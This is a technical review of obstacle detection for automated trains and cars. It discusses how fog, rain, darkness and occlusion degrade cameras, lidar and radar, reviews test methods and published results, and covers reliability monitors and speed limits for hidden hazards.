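Detecting an object is not enough to decide whether to brake for it. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) showed 15 still pictures taken from the front of a train to 33 train drivers. The drivers rated the danger in each picture from 1 to 10, explained their rating, and described what would make the situation more or less dangerous. Passengers standing behind the safety line on a platform received an average rating of 1.9, and a person walking between the rails received 7.9. On the track, a flat pile of cardboard received 3.8 and a pram received 8.0.

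Müller and Schmidt sorted the drivers' 11,741 statements by subject. For objects and animals, the drivers talked most about what the thing was. For people, they also talked a great deal about the person's position, actions and possible state of mind. They thought someone in a safety vest probably knew the dangers, and someone in a hood might not notice the train. Several drivers expected a mother to run after the pram, although nobody was visible near it. Drivers also said they would not worry about a leaning tree if they knew it had leaned that way for months.

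Müller and Schmidt conclude that identifying objects is not enough, because harmless and dangerous cases often belong to the same class. If trains braked for every person near the track, they could hardly run. The interviews show what drivers consider when they have time to study a picture, but not how quickly they judge a situation in a cab or how often they are right. Many of the cues are visible only at close range. When a person is 6 pixels wide in the image, it is impossible to see whether they are looking at the train. By the time they are close enough to tell, a train travelling at 100 kilometres per hour may no longer be able to stop. The cues are more useful for deciding when to sound the horn or slow down near a station.

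### Asking whether the space is free

Software can check the space that the train needs for anything that should not be there, whether it is a sofa or a cow. This makes obstacle detection simpler, because developers can describe the empty track instead of naming everything that might lie on it. The rails are a standard distance apart, a map shows their course, and every ordinary journey supplies more pictures of clear track. RailGoerl24 includes a laser scan of part of the test site, which software can use to subtract the known background and examine what remains.

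Testing also becomes easier, because testers can describe obstacles by size, position and contrast, as in the measurements of human drivers with objects of 0.4 square metres. They then don't need separate tests for a sofa and a cow if both are large enough and stand out equally well. This assumes that nothing else about an object affects the detector, which is easier to defend for a lidar, which measures shape directly, than for a trained camera model.

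Neumaier and colleagues accept that a general detector is feasible in principle but prefer to detect specific classes. This lets developers link each requirement to suitable training and test data, and they expect a general detector to need more training data. Accident figures partly support their choice. From European and German statistics, Tagiew estimates that collisions with people make up about 70% of fatal accidents and collisions with cars about 24%, so a detector for these two classes would cover most fatal accidents. But rocks and landslides, which kill far fewer people, can derail a train full of passengers, and the tolerable rate for accidents with several deaths is 100 times lower than for accidents with one.

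The main drawback of the free-space question is false alarms, because many things that enter the tube are harmless. Suppose a train meets a plastic bag, a bird or another harmless object once in 10 hours, and a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours. If it stopped for everything, it would make 1,000 unnecessary stops for each necessary one and exceed the KOMPAS limit a thousandfold. To meet the limit, the software would have to ignore 999 out of 1,000 harmless objects. It can do that only by identifying them, or at least estimating how large and solid they are. If it also ignored 1 in 100 dangerous obstacles by mistake, it would use up the whole 1% allowance for misses.

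The software therefore still has to identify some objects, namely those the train may ignore. If engineers leave a harmless object off this list, the train stops unnecessarily, which is safer than the collision that could result from leaving something off a list of dangerous objects. The remaining danger is that the software mistakes something dangerous for an item on the harmless list, such as a person under a plastic sheet for an empty bag.

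Perception models have difficulty even with grass. Bätz and colleagues tested how well models could identify vegetation in images. The best model's predictions overlapped with the labels by 90% over the whole image, but by only 60% between the rails. Models trained on an older railway dataset, which doesn't label plants on the track as vegetation, reached at most 24% there. The result between the rails comes from only 65 images, but a free-space detector must constantly assess that area.

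The software also has to know exactly where the tube is. When Bätz and colleagues had models trace the rails, the best one scored 0.63 out of 1 with a tolerance of about 16 centimetres. A map can supply the course of the track, but then errors in measuring distance matter more. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, a 10-metre error in the distance to an object 300 metres away shifts its estimated position about 1.5 metres sideways relative to the track. That could be enough for the software to mistake a passenger waiting on a platform for someone on the rails, or the reverse.

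Checking whether the tube is free often gives too late a warning about people near the track. Someone standing at the edge of a platform is outside the tube until they step off, and by then the train may be unable to stop. A wider tube would give more warning, but it would also include every waiting passenger. Stations therefore need lower speeds, barriers or a detector that follows people's movements. The free-space check is better suited to the line between stations, where few people have reason to be near the track.

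Closing the environment with a fence keeps out most people and large animals but not birds, plastic bags or snow, so the train meets far fewer dangerous obstacles but almost as many harmless ones. A tunnel with platform doors keeps out most obstacles of both kinds.

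## Physical tests in fog, rain, darkness and glare

Fences can keep people off a railway line, but they don't prevent fog. Poor weather and lighting reduce the information about a signal or an obstacle that reaches the sensor, before the model receives an image. Engineers can calculate some of these losses but must measure others in test chambers, on test tracks or on the road.

### How fog hides an obstacle

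Fog droplets scatter light away from the straight line between an object and the camera, and scatter other light into it. With distance, the object and its background fade towards the same grey. The contrast between them, meaning their difference in brightness, falls according to

C(d) = C₀ × exp(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air, d is the distance in metres and β describes how dense the fog is. Meteorologists usually give the visibility V instead, which is commonly the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. Because exp(−3.9) is about 0.02, V is about 3.9/β.

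In fog with a visibility V of 200 metres, an object 100 metres away keeps exp(−1.95), or about 14%, of its contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so it returns with exp(−3.9), or about 2%, of its clear-air strength. At night, light from a train's own headlights also crosses the fog twice, and droplets close to the lamps reflect some of it back into the camera.

The percentages depend on how visibility is defined. *FogDrive* (2026), a collection of synthetic driving scenes with three densities of fog, defines it as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes V about 3.0/β. Under this definition, a visibility of 200 metres leaves 22% of the contrast and 5% of the lidar pulse at 100 metres. Two tests "at 200 metres" that use different definitions may therefore involve quite different fogs.

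Suppose a person's dark coat differs from its background by 100 of a camera's 256 brightness levels in clear air. In the first of these fogs, the difference shrinks to less than one level at about 236 metres. Averaging over many pixels may recover slightly fainter differences, but beyond some distance the picture is the same whether or not the person is there. A model must therefore give the same output in both cases, so it either misses the person or raises a false alarm on empty track, and training cannot remove that error. A camera with 4,096 levels would extend the 236-metre limit only to about 380 metres, well short of the 607 metres a train needs to stop from 100 kilometres per hour.

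Much thinner fog can also shorten the distance at which drivers notice objects. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres, while a French road standard sets the limit at 400 metres, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020). In Tagiew's figures, a drop in contrast from 30% to 8% cut the distance at which drivers noticed an object from more than 750 metres to 240. When visibility is 700 metres, contrast drops by the same amount over 240 metres, although the French standard would not count these conditions as fog.

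### What each sensor loses

Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, surveyed sensors that can detect an obstacle where a road crosses a railway. They rated how well each type copes with bad conditions:

| Sensor | Robustness | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low | Identifies objects by shape and colour | Glare, rain, fog and darkness |
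| Thermal or night-vision camera | Medium to high | Finds people and animals in the dark | Poor at telling objects apart |
| Lidar | Medium | Measures shape and position accurately | Rain and dense fog |
| Radar | Very high | Works in nearly all weather and light | Coarse resolution |
| Wire loop under the road | High | Hardly affected by weather | Detects only metal |

Radar works in fog because its waves are much longer than fog droplets. A 77-gigahertz automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets measure 1 to 40 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). *FogDrive* therefore leaves its radar data unchanged in fog. Raindrops are closer in size to the radar waves, and measurements by a US military laboratory in 1988 showed that rain impaired radar more than other weather did.

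The long wavelength also makes radar imprecise. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, this is 0.04 radians, or 24 metres at a distance of 607 metres. Such a radar could not distinguish a person on the track from one on the platform beside it. Yan and Bengtsson also warn that radar may fail to detect rocks and even children.

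Thermal cameras record heat radiation, typically at wavelengths of about 10 micrometres. This is close to the size of many fog droplets, so their performance in fog depends on droplet size. Yan and Bengtsson rate them as robust in fog, but elsewhere describe them as easily affected by weather. A thermal camera also needs an object to differ in temperature from its surroundings. It can pick out a warm person on cold ballast, but may miss a fallen tree or a rock on the track.

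Falling rain blurs edges in a camera's picture, and drops on the lens or windscreen put parts of the picture out of focus. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) compared a thermal and a colour camera behind a car's windscreen. On dry glass, the colour camera was sharper, and the detector detected a pedestrian with more than 95% confidence in both pictures. Droplets badly degraded the colour picture, but the thermal camera lost no sharpness at the droplet sizes tested.

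Raindrops, snowflakes and fog droplets reflect lidar pulses and so produce false points. Filters can remove isolated points, but fog produces dense clusters that look more like solid objects. Other filters remove weak returns, but in the fog described above, a person 100 metres away returns only 2% of the normal signal. A filter strict enough to remove the fog may therefore also remove the person.

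A camera receives too little light in darkness and too much in glare. Once low sun has driven a pixel to its maximum value, any brighter light gives the same reading, so a lit lamp can look the same as an unlit one. A shorter exposure preserves detail in the bright area but darkens the rest of the picture. Yan and Bengtsson list glare among the weaknesses of cameras but report no controlled test of it. Railways can at least predict where and when glare will occur.

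Yan and Bengtsson describe trained networks that remove haze or streaks of rain from pictures. These networks can strengthen a faint outline that the camera recorded, but where it recorded nothing, they can only fill in what similar pictures tend to show, which on a railway is usually empty track.

### Fog chambers and artificial rain

Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that tests with real sensors remain necessary because it is hard to simulate how sensors interact with their surroundings. Researchers also test in artificial weather, because real weather is hard to schedule and never repeats exactly.

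Many of these tests use a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand run by the French public agency Cerema. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes it as 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high. Nozzles produce two kinds of fog, with droplets averaging 2 or 6 micrometres in diameter. The researchers compared cameras at four levels of visibility between 10 and 60 metres, using mannequins in different clothes and an oncoming car with halogen headlights. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) tested lidar in the same chamber, with targets that included child and adult mannequins, a tyre and an old exhaust pipe.

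Thick fog over a short distance can reproduce the contrast loss of thin fog over a long one, because the loss depends only on the fog's extinction coefficient (β) multiplied by the distance (d). An object 607 metres away in fog with a visibility of 1,000 metres keeps about 9% of its contrast. An object 30 metres away in a test chamber keeps the same share when visibility is about 49 metres. But a person at 30 metres appears 20 times as tall as one at 607 metres, and returns at least 400 times as much lidar light even without fog. The chamber reproduces the loss of contrast but not the small size of a distant obstacle, so a detector that passes there could still fail on the line.

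The droplets in the chamber are similar in size to those of natural fog, which matters because fogs with the same visibility but different droplet sizes can affect lidar differently. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024), a simulation study, calculated fog's effect on lidar from droplet sizes and, more simply, from visibility alone. The simpler method overestimated how well a lidar detector would perform, although the two methods gave comparable results in moderate fog. A test report should therefore state the type of fog as well as the visibility.

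Artificial rain is harder to match to the real thing. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from two European facilities:

| Facility | Rain setting (mm per hour) | Measured rain (mm per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, Germany | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA, Germany | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA, Germany | 50 | 31.2 |
| Cerema, France | 17 | 19 |
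| Cerema, France | 50 | 39 |
| Cerema, France | 175 | 139 |

A setting of 50 produced about 31 millimetres per hour at one site and 39 at the other. In an earlier experiment with artificial rain, lidar returns from a target weakened as the rain increased but partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour. The experimenters attributed this to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. Someone who looked only at the settings might have concluded that lidar performs better when rain becomes very heavy.

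Xia and colleagues propose comparing the sizes and speeds of artificial drops with those of real rain. They collected about 10,000 samples of real rain and measured artificial rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. For each possible path of a test vehicle, they calculated the intensity of real rain that the artificial rain most resembled and a realism score with a maximum of 1. The two paths they recommend corresponded to 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour, but their realism scores were only 0.43 and 0.46. Tests in an area 7.2 metres long also show little about seeing through 600 metres of rain. Heavier rain cannot make up for the shorter distance, as thicker fog can, because heavier rain usually has larger drops.

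### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

Darkness is easier to test because it occurs every night. Many cars now have automatic emergency braking that responds to pedestrians. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, began rating how well these systems work at night. In the first round, four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned only a basic score or no credit (IIHS, *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022).

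Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, varied the street lighting and the pedestrian's clothing. Three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, drove at 40 kilometres per hour towards an adult mannequin on a crossing. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the joints and limbs. The crossing was unlit or had 10 or 20 lux of lighting. US road authorities recommend 20 lux.

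The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda hit it in 84% of its trials and the Mazda in 88%, but the Subaru in only 2%. Some average reductions in speed before impact were:

| Clothing and lighting | Honda | Mazda |
|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams, no street lighting | 0% | 30% |
| Black, high beams, no street lighting | 40% | 68% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0% | 53–62% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% |

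The Subaru stopped for the mannequin in almost every trial under the same lighting, which suggests that darkness alone did not cause the other cars' failures. The cars had different sensors, so better hardware may explain part of the difference and better training the rest. Still, with one collision in 53 trials, the Subaru's true failure rate could be as high as about 9%, even if the trials were independent. The 59% figure also does not estimate the failure rate on real roads, because the researchers chose the mix of clothing and lighting and stopped some series early when the result was clear.

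Reflective strips help human drivers recognise a moving person, but the Honda and the Mazda did not brake at all for the mannequin wearing them. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the human outline. They could not say whether the same would happen with work clothing that has strips on a fluorescent background. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president called it "untenable" that safety clothing might make people harder for the technology to recognise.

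The US motoring organisation AAA (2025) tested that kind of clothing later the same year, on a closed course at 25 miles per hour. By day, cars avoided the pedestrian target in high-visibility clothing 95% of the time. At night, the clothing improved the response of some systems but made others fail to detect the target. Overall, the cars avoided 60% of collisions at night, up from none in 2019. AAA used a small sample of four cars, newer versions of models it had tested before, according to 105.9 The Brew's *AAA Tests Automatic Braking Technology* (2025).

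This matters for railways because track workers wear high-visibility clothing. Train drivers notice a person in a safety jacket from much further away than one without, but a trained detector may not. Testing with a standard target also makes an open-ended task look simpler than it is. Kidd and Spivey point out that testing organisations use standardised mannequins, which may encourage manufacturers to build systems that recognise the mannequin better than they recognise people.

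### Weather in real recordings

Recordings from ordinary driving contain real weather, but it is often poorly labelled. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) uses nuScenes, a public collection of road scenes, to study lidar detection in rain. It counts a scene as rainy if the word "rain" appears in its text description. The label does not give the intensity or distinguish falling rain from a wet road, and some "clear" scenes may have roads still wet from earlier rain. The rainy and clear scenes also come from different places with different traffic, so a difference in detection errors between them may not be due to rain.

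The test portion has only 24 rainy daylight scenes. Even with no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 12% per scene. Radar data are also scarce. One collection that Yan and Bengtsson describe as notable has about three hours of labelled recordings, covering clear weather, night, rain, fog and snow.

Real recordings, such as the much larger set that Lazar and colleagues used for road signs, show how often conditions occur but are less useful for finding what causes a failure. Controlled tests, such as the simulated approaches to a stop sign, can identify the cause but are a poor guide to how often the conditions occur.

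### Combining sensors

Each sensor loses different information, so many designs use several. Yan and Bengtsson distinguish three ways of combining them: merging the raw data, merging features extracted from each sensor's data, and combining conclusions drawn separately from each sensor's data. Merging raw data preserves the most detail but requires precise alignment, and one degraded sensor can spoil the whole result. Combining conclusions is simpler and makes it easier to replace or ignore a sensor, but it discards weak evidence from individual sensors that might have been convincing when combined.

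The rule for combining the sensors' outputs also affects how often the train misses people and brakes for false alarms. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of people, and their misses are independent. If the train brakes when either sensor reports a person, it misses 1% of people, but false alarms roughly double. In dense fog, the camera detects nobody and the miss rate returns to 10%. If the train brakes only when both sensors report a person, it has fewer false alarms in clear weather but never brakes for anyone in dense fog. The software therefore has to detect when the camera is unreliable and stop relying on it.

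### Monitors that learn where a model is unreliable

Hoss and colleagues report that a United Nations regulation requires automated lane-keeping systems to detect conditions that shorten their field of view. One approach is a monitor that learns from past errors which conditions make a model unreliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents one that uses fuzzy logic, in which something can partly belong to a category.

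They ran a standard object detector on pictures from BDD100K, the large collection of road images, and recorded where it missed objects. For each picture, they also noted the weather, type of road and time of day, and measured its brightness, contrast and clarity. Their program grouped similar conditions around typical examples. A new picture belongs to a group to the degree

μ = 1 / (1 + D² / σ²)

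where D is its distance from the typical example and σ is the spread of the group. A picture identical to the example has a membership of 1, and one at a distance of σ has a membership of 0.5. A rule for each group then predicts whether the detector will be reliable.

Training produced ten groups, and the rules marked two as unreliable: dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights, and certain city streets on overcast days. They marked snowy city streets by day as reliable. People can read these rules and write them into an operational design domain, which is an advantage over a monitor that is itself a neural network. They should also check the rules first, as the surprising result for snow shows.

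As a safety check, the monitor did poorly. Salvi and colleagues tested it on new pictures that met the resulting domain definition, and counted as hazardous any failure to detect a stopped car ahead that could lead to a collision:

| Monitor | Share of pictures with a hazardous miss that it caught | Share of pictures needlessly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 77% |
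| Fuzzy-logic monitor | 0% | 3% |

The fuzzy-logic monitor rarely interfered, but it caught none of the hazardous misses, which remained in about 0.5% of pictures. That is only about 11 cases among the roughly 2,300 pictures tested, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the monitor can improve safety, but their figures do not support this for hazardous misses. They say the gain was low because the domain definition had already excluded the worst conditions. Caught and remaining misses should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%, so the comparison is rough.

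The method assumes that conditions predict errors. Fog or darkness can make a whole group of pictures unreliable, but a detector may also miss one car in good light because of the car's colour or angle, and that kind of error cannot be identified from a description of the weather. The method also depends on correct weather labels and on a separate monitor that detects when the vehicle has left its operational design domain.

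### Correcting the output

Software can replace a doubtful output with a more cautious one instead of rejecting it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) did this in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* for a simulated car that keeps to its lane and follows another vehicle. Two trained models estimate the car's position in the lane, its direction and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

Miao and colleagues first collected about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values in 20 kinds of weather. They then trained another network to return a set of possible true states for each estimate. As the car drives, the software picks the most dangerous state in that set, and the car acts as if it were true. For example, if the true distance has ranged from 12 to 24 metres when the estimate was 20 metres, the car behaves as if the vehicle ahead were 12 metres away.

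The experiment covered 54 combinations of three tracks, three steering programs and six kinds of weather, five of them chosen to be difficult. With perfect information, the car was safe in every run. With the trained models alone, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather runs and left its lane or hit the other vehicle in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 runs safe, and those 33 runs took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect information. Nine of the 12 remaining failures involved the same steering program, while another program had none, so the result depends on the steering program as well as on perception.

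Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays safe if the set always contains the true state. In their test data, the set contained it 91.2% of the time, and they attribute all 12 failures to cases where it did not. The guarantee therefore depends on the network that describes the perception models' errors, and that network, like the models, learned from a sample of weather.

The proof also requires that any action safe in the most dangerous state is safe in every less dangerous one. Braking for a vehicle ahead usually meets this condition, but steering may not, because a car whose perception system wrongly places it at the left edge of its lane may steer off the right edge. Trains do not steer, so the method should suit them better, except where stopping is dangerous.

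### Slowing down when visibility falls

The same reasoning applies to an obstacle detector in fog. "No obstacle" could mean that the track is clear or that a person is just beyond the distance at which the detector still works. The train should therefore travel slowly enough to stop within that distance. Yan and Bengtsson likewise suggest running trains more slowly when the weather is too bad for reliable detection.

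At half the visibility distance, an object always keeps about 14% of its contrast. If a detector needed that much contrast and nothing else limited it, a train with the braking assumed earlier could travel at about 90 kilometres per hour when visibility was 1,000 metres, 38 at 200 metres and 17 at 50 metres. Engineers would have to test a real detector with small, distant and unusual objects to find how much contrast it needs.

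Railways have two ways to limit the loss of speed. The software can measure visibility by checking how many masts along the line it can detect, since a map gives their distances. A mast is taller than a person and may stand out more, so the safe distance would have to be shorter than the distance to the last visible mast. At level crossings, railways can also put sensors beside the road. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, an object 20 metres from a camera keeps 68% of its contrast, and equipment at the crossing can report the object to the train by data link long before the train's own camera could detect it.

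Reading signals depends less on such measures, because the train can treat a signal hidden by fog as red. For obstacles, safety depends on correctly estimating how far away the detector can still find them.

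## Occlusion and unfamiliar objects

A detector can also fail in clear air. Something may hide most or all of a person from the camera. Or an object may be in full view but of a kind missing from the training images, so the model has no suitable output for it. Training a classifier to tell people from cars more accurately would not help in either case.

### A speed for what the camera cannot see

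Software can prepare for a hidden person as it does for fog, by limiting speed. It assumes that someone stands behind every obstruction and may step out at any moment, and it keeps the car slow enough to stop. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, work out the limit for a car passing parked vehicles. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

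v = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

where s is the distance to the point where the person could step out, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. With 12 metres of sight, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the limit is √(12.25 + 168) − 3.5 ≈ 9.9 metres per second, or about 36 kilometres per hour.

Other assumptions give different limits. Graubohm and colleagues' example uses a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6.5 metres per second squared, which lowers the limit to 27 kilometres per hour. On ice, where a car may brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the limit would be 14 kilometres per hour.

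The limit also falls as the car gets closer to the obstruction, because s shrinks. It stops mattering only when the car is so close that it will have passed before the person can reach its path. If the person has to walk a distance d at speed w, this takes d/w seconds. A car at constant speed is therefore safe if it needs no more distance to stop than it covers in that time:

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ v × d/w, so v ≤ 2a × (d/w − t)

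Suppose the person is 1 metre from the car's path and walks at 1.6 metres per second. With the original reaction time and braking rate, the car may drive no faster than about 6 kilometres per hour. If the nearest hiding place is 1.9 metres from the path, the limit rises to about 35 kilometres per hour. Graubohm and colleagues also stress the value of passing parked vehicles at a distance.

They simulated a narrow street where that was impossible. A car 2.1 metres wide passed three parked motorhomes with 32.5 centimetres to spare. Without the rule, it drove at the posted limit of 30 kilometres per hour and took 16.8 seconds. With the rule and their example assumptions, it took 29.1 seconds and slowed to below walking pace at each motorhome. When they assumed icy roads, slow reactions and pedestrians who ran as fast as sprinters, it took 76 seconds. Even the slower drives would not have prevented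 every collision, since a child could jump out of one of the parked vehicles.

A designer can let the car drive faster by excluding some situations from those it must plan for. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, has the car plan for the worst case except for situations defined as unreasonable. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone which situations are unreasonable, and that either the street must be changed to remove the risk or the public must accept some accidents in the excluded situations.

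On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. The child had minor injuries. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

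The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time. This concerns the car's speed more than its detection. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about half a metre to slow from 6 miles per hour to a stop, so a slightly slower approach might have avoided the collision.

### Why a main-line train needs other measures

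With the braking assumed earlier, a train with 12 metres of sight could travel at only 11 kilometres per hour. At 100 kilometres per hour, it needs 607 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in about 22 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 35 metres. To follow the rule at that speed, the railway would have to clear everything that could hide a person from a strip 35 metres wide on each side of the track, and the train would have to brake for anyone who appeared there. If someone can hide 3 metres from the danger zone, the permitted speed under the formula is zero, because they can reach the track before the brakes act.

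Hedges, noise barriers and bridge piers beside main lines can hide people from an approaching train, so safety at line speed depends on people staying off the track, which fences make more likely. At level crossings, where people have to cross, trackside sensors can see behind obstructions. Yan and Bengtsson explain that software using a train-mounted camera must first find the rails in the image to know where to search. A fixed camera always sees the same area, so engineers can mark that area once, and a second camera across the crossing can cover what the first cannot see.

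A trackside sensor can detect only what is there now. The crossing has to be clear when the train is 607 metres away and stay clear for the 22 seconds until it arrives, so the sensor works best together with barriers that have already closed. The remaining measure is to slow the train at chosen places. At 30 kilometres per hour, the strip shrinks from 35 metres to 13. Slowing down may be practical at a station or beside a work site, but not along a whole line.

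### Experiments with hidden pedestrians

Assuming the worst everywhere adds a lot of travel time, so researchers have tried to account for how likely a hidden person is. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, simulated a car approaching a crossing where a parked truck hid pedestrians who stepped out at random times. They first used many simulated drives to estimate the probability of passing safely from each position and speed of the car. During a drive, the car keeps its speed while this probability is above a chosen target, and otherwise changes speed to raise the probability.

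They compared this with several other methods in 50 trials each. These are the results for a car that started 120 metres away at 6 metres per second, with a target of 95%:

| Method | Trials without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a constant speed | 74% | 9.3 s |
| Learned driving model | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Always stop at the crossing | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Brake whenever there is any risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
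| Keep the probability above the target | 98% | 23.5 s |

The probability method was as safe as braking at any risk and took a quarter less time. But one collision in 50 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%, so the experiment does not confirm that the method meets the 95% target. Wang and colleagues also set how often pedestrians would step out. On a real street or railway, engineers would have to estimate this, and the estimate would be least reliable where people rarely appear.

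The learned model was trained to imitate an expert in the same simulator. From two other starting points, it completed only 53% and 80% of trials safely. Wang and colleagues explain that a model cannot learn to link a dangerous object with a safe action when the object is not in the sensor data. It could still learn to slow down beside parked trucks if its training drives included enough of them. Wang and colleagues think that differences between the model's training and their test may also have contributed.

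Other simulations found a similar trade-off. In *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a car set its speed according to the risk from imaginary vehicles in areas hidden from its sensors. It took 1.48 times as long to cross a junction, and its average collision rate fell to as little as a sixth. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) describes one encounter with a pedestrian between parked cars. A planner that kept track of hidden areas had already slowed down, detected the person at 6.5 metres and stopped. A planner that did not track them was still at its initial speed when it detected the person at 5 metres, and it avoided a collision by swerving, which a train cannot do.

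### Detecting people who are partly hidden

Most hidden people are partly visible at some point, and a detector that recognises a head above a car bonnet gains valuable time. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, list published results on CityPersons, a collection of street scenes. The detectors date from 2019 to 2022, so newer ones may do better. The figures are average miss rates:

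| Detector | At least 90% visible | 65–90% visible | Less than 65% visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (2019) | 7.3% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 6.1% | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| APD (2020) | 5.8% | 8.3% | 46.6% |
| F2DNet (2022) | not given | not given | 32.6% |

Hiding a small part of a person makes little difference, but the detectors missed a third to a half of people who were mostly or substantially hidden. These miss rates are averages over nine threshold settings, which range from one false alarm per image to one per 100 images. At 10 images a second, even the strictest setting would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on a train. A setting with few enough false alarms for use on a train would miss more people.

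Feifel and colleagues criticise the usual way of comparing detectors because it counts only people who are at least 65% visible, so it can leave out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. They propose separate scores for people close enough to matter for braking, and put that distance at 22 metres for a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour. For a train, the people who matter most are far away, but all the groups in the table leave out anyone less than 50 pixels high. That limit would exclude the person 607 metres away in the earlier example, who was 21 pixels high.

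In street scenes, hidden people are often also distant or badly lit. To isolate the effect of occlusion, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues compiled 724 pictures of 820 people who were between 0 and 99% hidden, and tested seven detectors on them (*The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, 2022). Most detectors began to find markedly fewer people once more than half the body was hidden. Two still found most people at up to 60% occlusion, but they raised roughly 100 times as many false alarms as some of the others. In one picture of a partly hidden pedestrian, one of these two gave 84 detections and another detector gave four, with one correct detection each.

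Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that the miss rate rose by an average of 21.1 percentage points when lower-body joints were hidden, 12.2 points for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A car typically hides the legs, as would a low wall or a platform edge on a railway.

Detectors could at least report that a person is partly hidden, so that the vehicle allows a wider margin. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) do this in *Occlusion for Free* by comparing two estimates of the person's distance. One is based on the height of the detector's box, which usually spans the whole person even if their legs are hidden. The other comes from a model that estimates the distance to each visible surface. If the person is partly hidden, the nearest surface in the box often belongs to the object in front of them. In one picture, the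 two estimates were 20.8 and 13.6 metres for a partly hidden pedestrian, but 10.5 and 10.7 metres for a visible one.

When Onyenweaku and colleagues compared a heavily hidden pedestrian with a visible one, the method ranked the pair correctly about 91% of the time. But it works only for people the detector found, and the detector missed 27% of the largely hidden pedestrians, compared with 3% of the visible ones. They also tried three common ways to make detectors handle occlusion better, such as masking parts of people during training. None improved detection on images from outside the training dataset, although they tested some versions only once.

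### How software flags unfamiliar objects

An ordinary classifier divides a total score of 100% among a fixed set of labels. If these are "track", "train" and "person", it has to give a sofa one of them. The simplest form of out-of-distribution detection flags an input when no label scores highly. This fails when the model gives a wrong label a high score, for example if it scores the sofa as 95% "train".

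A network converts each part of an image into a list of numbers, and another approach compares these lists. Parts that look alike have similar numbers, so the software can check how many training examples have numbers close to those of a new part. If there are few, it flags the part as unfamiliar. Anomaly segmentation applies a test of this kind to every pixel, so it also shows where the unfamiliar object is. The location matters because an object such as a sofa endangers a train only if it is on or near the track.

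On a railway, there is also plenty of ordinary track to learn from. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) describes a network that learns what the railway looks like and treats everything else as a possible obstacle. One version processes only a small part of the image at a time, since a network with a wider view might label a covered patch as track because track surrounds it. Another generates an image of the same scene without obstacles and identifies semantic differences between the two. Both put the free-space question from the earlier experiments into practice, and both depend on recognising normal track in all its forms, including when it is wet, overgrown or snow-covered.

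### Misses and false alarms on the benchmarks

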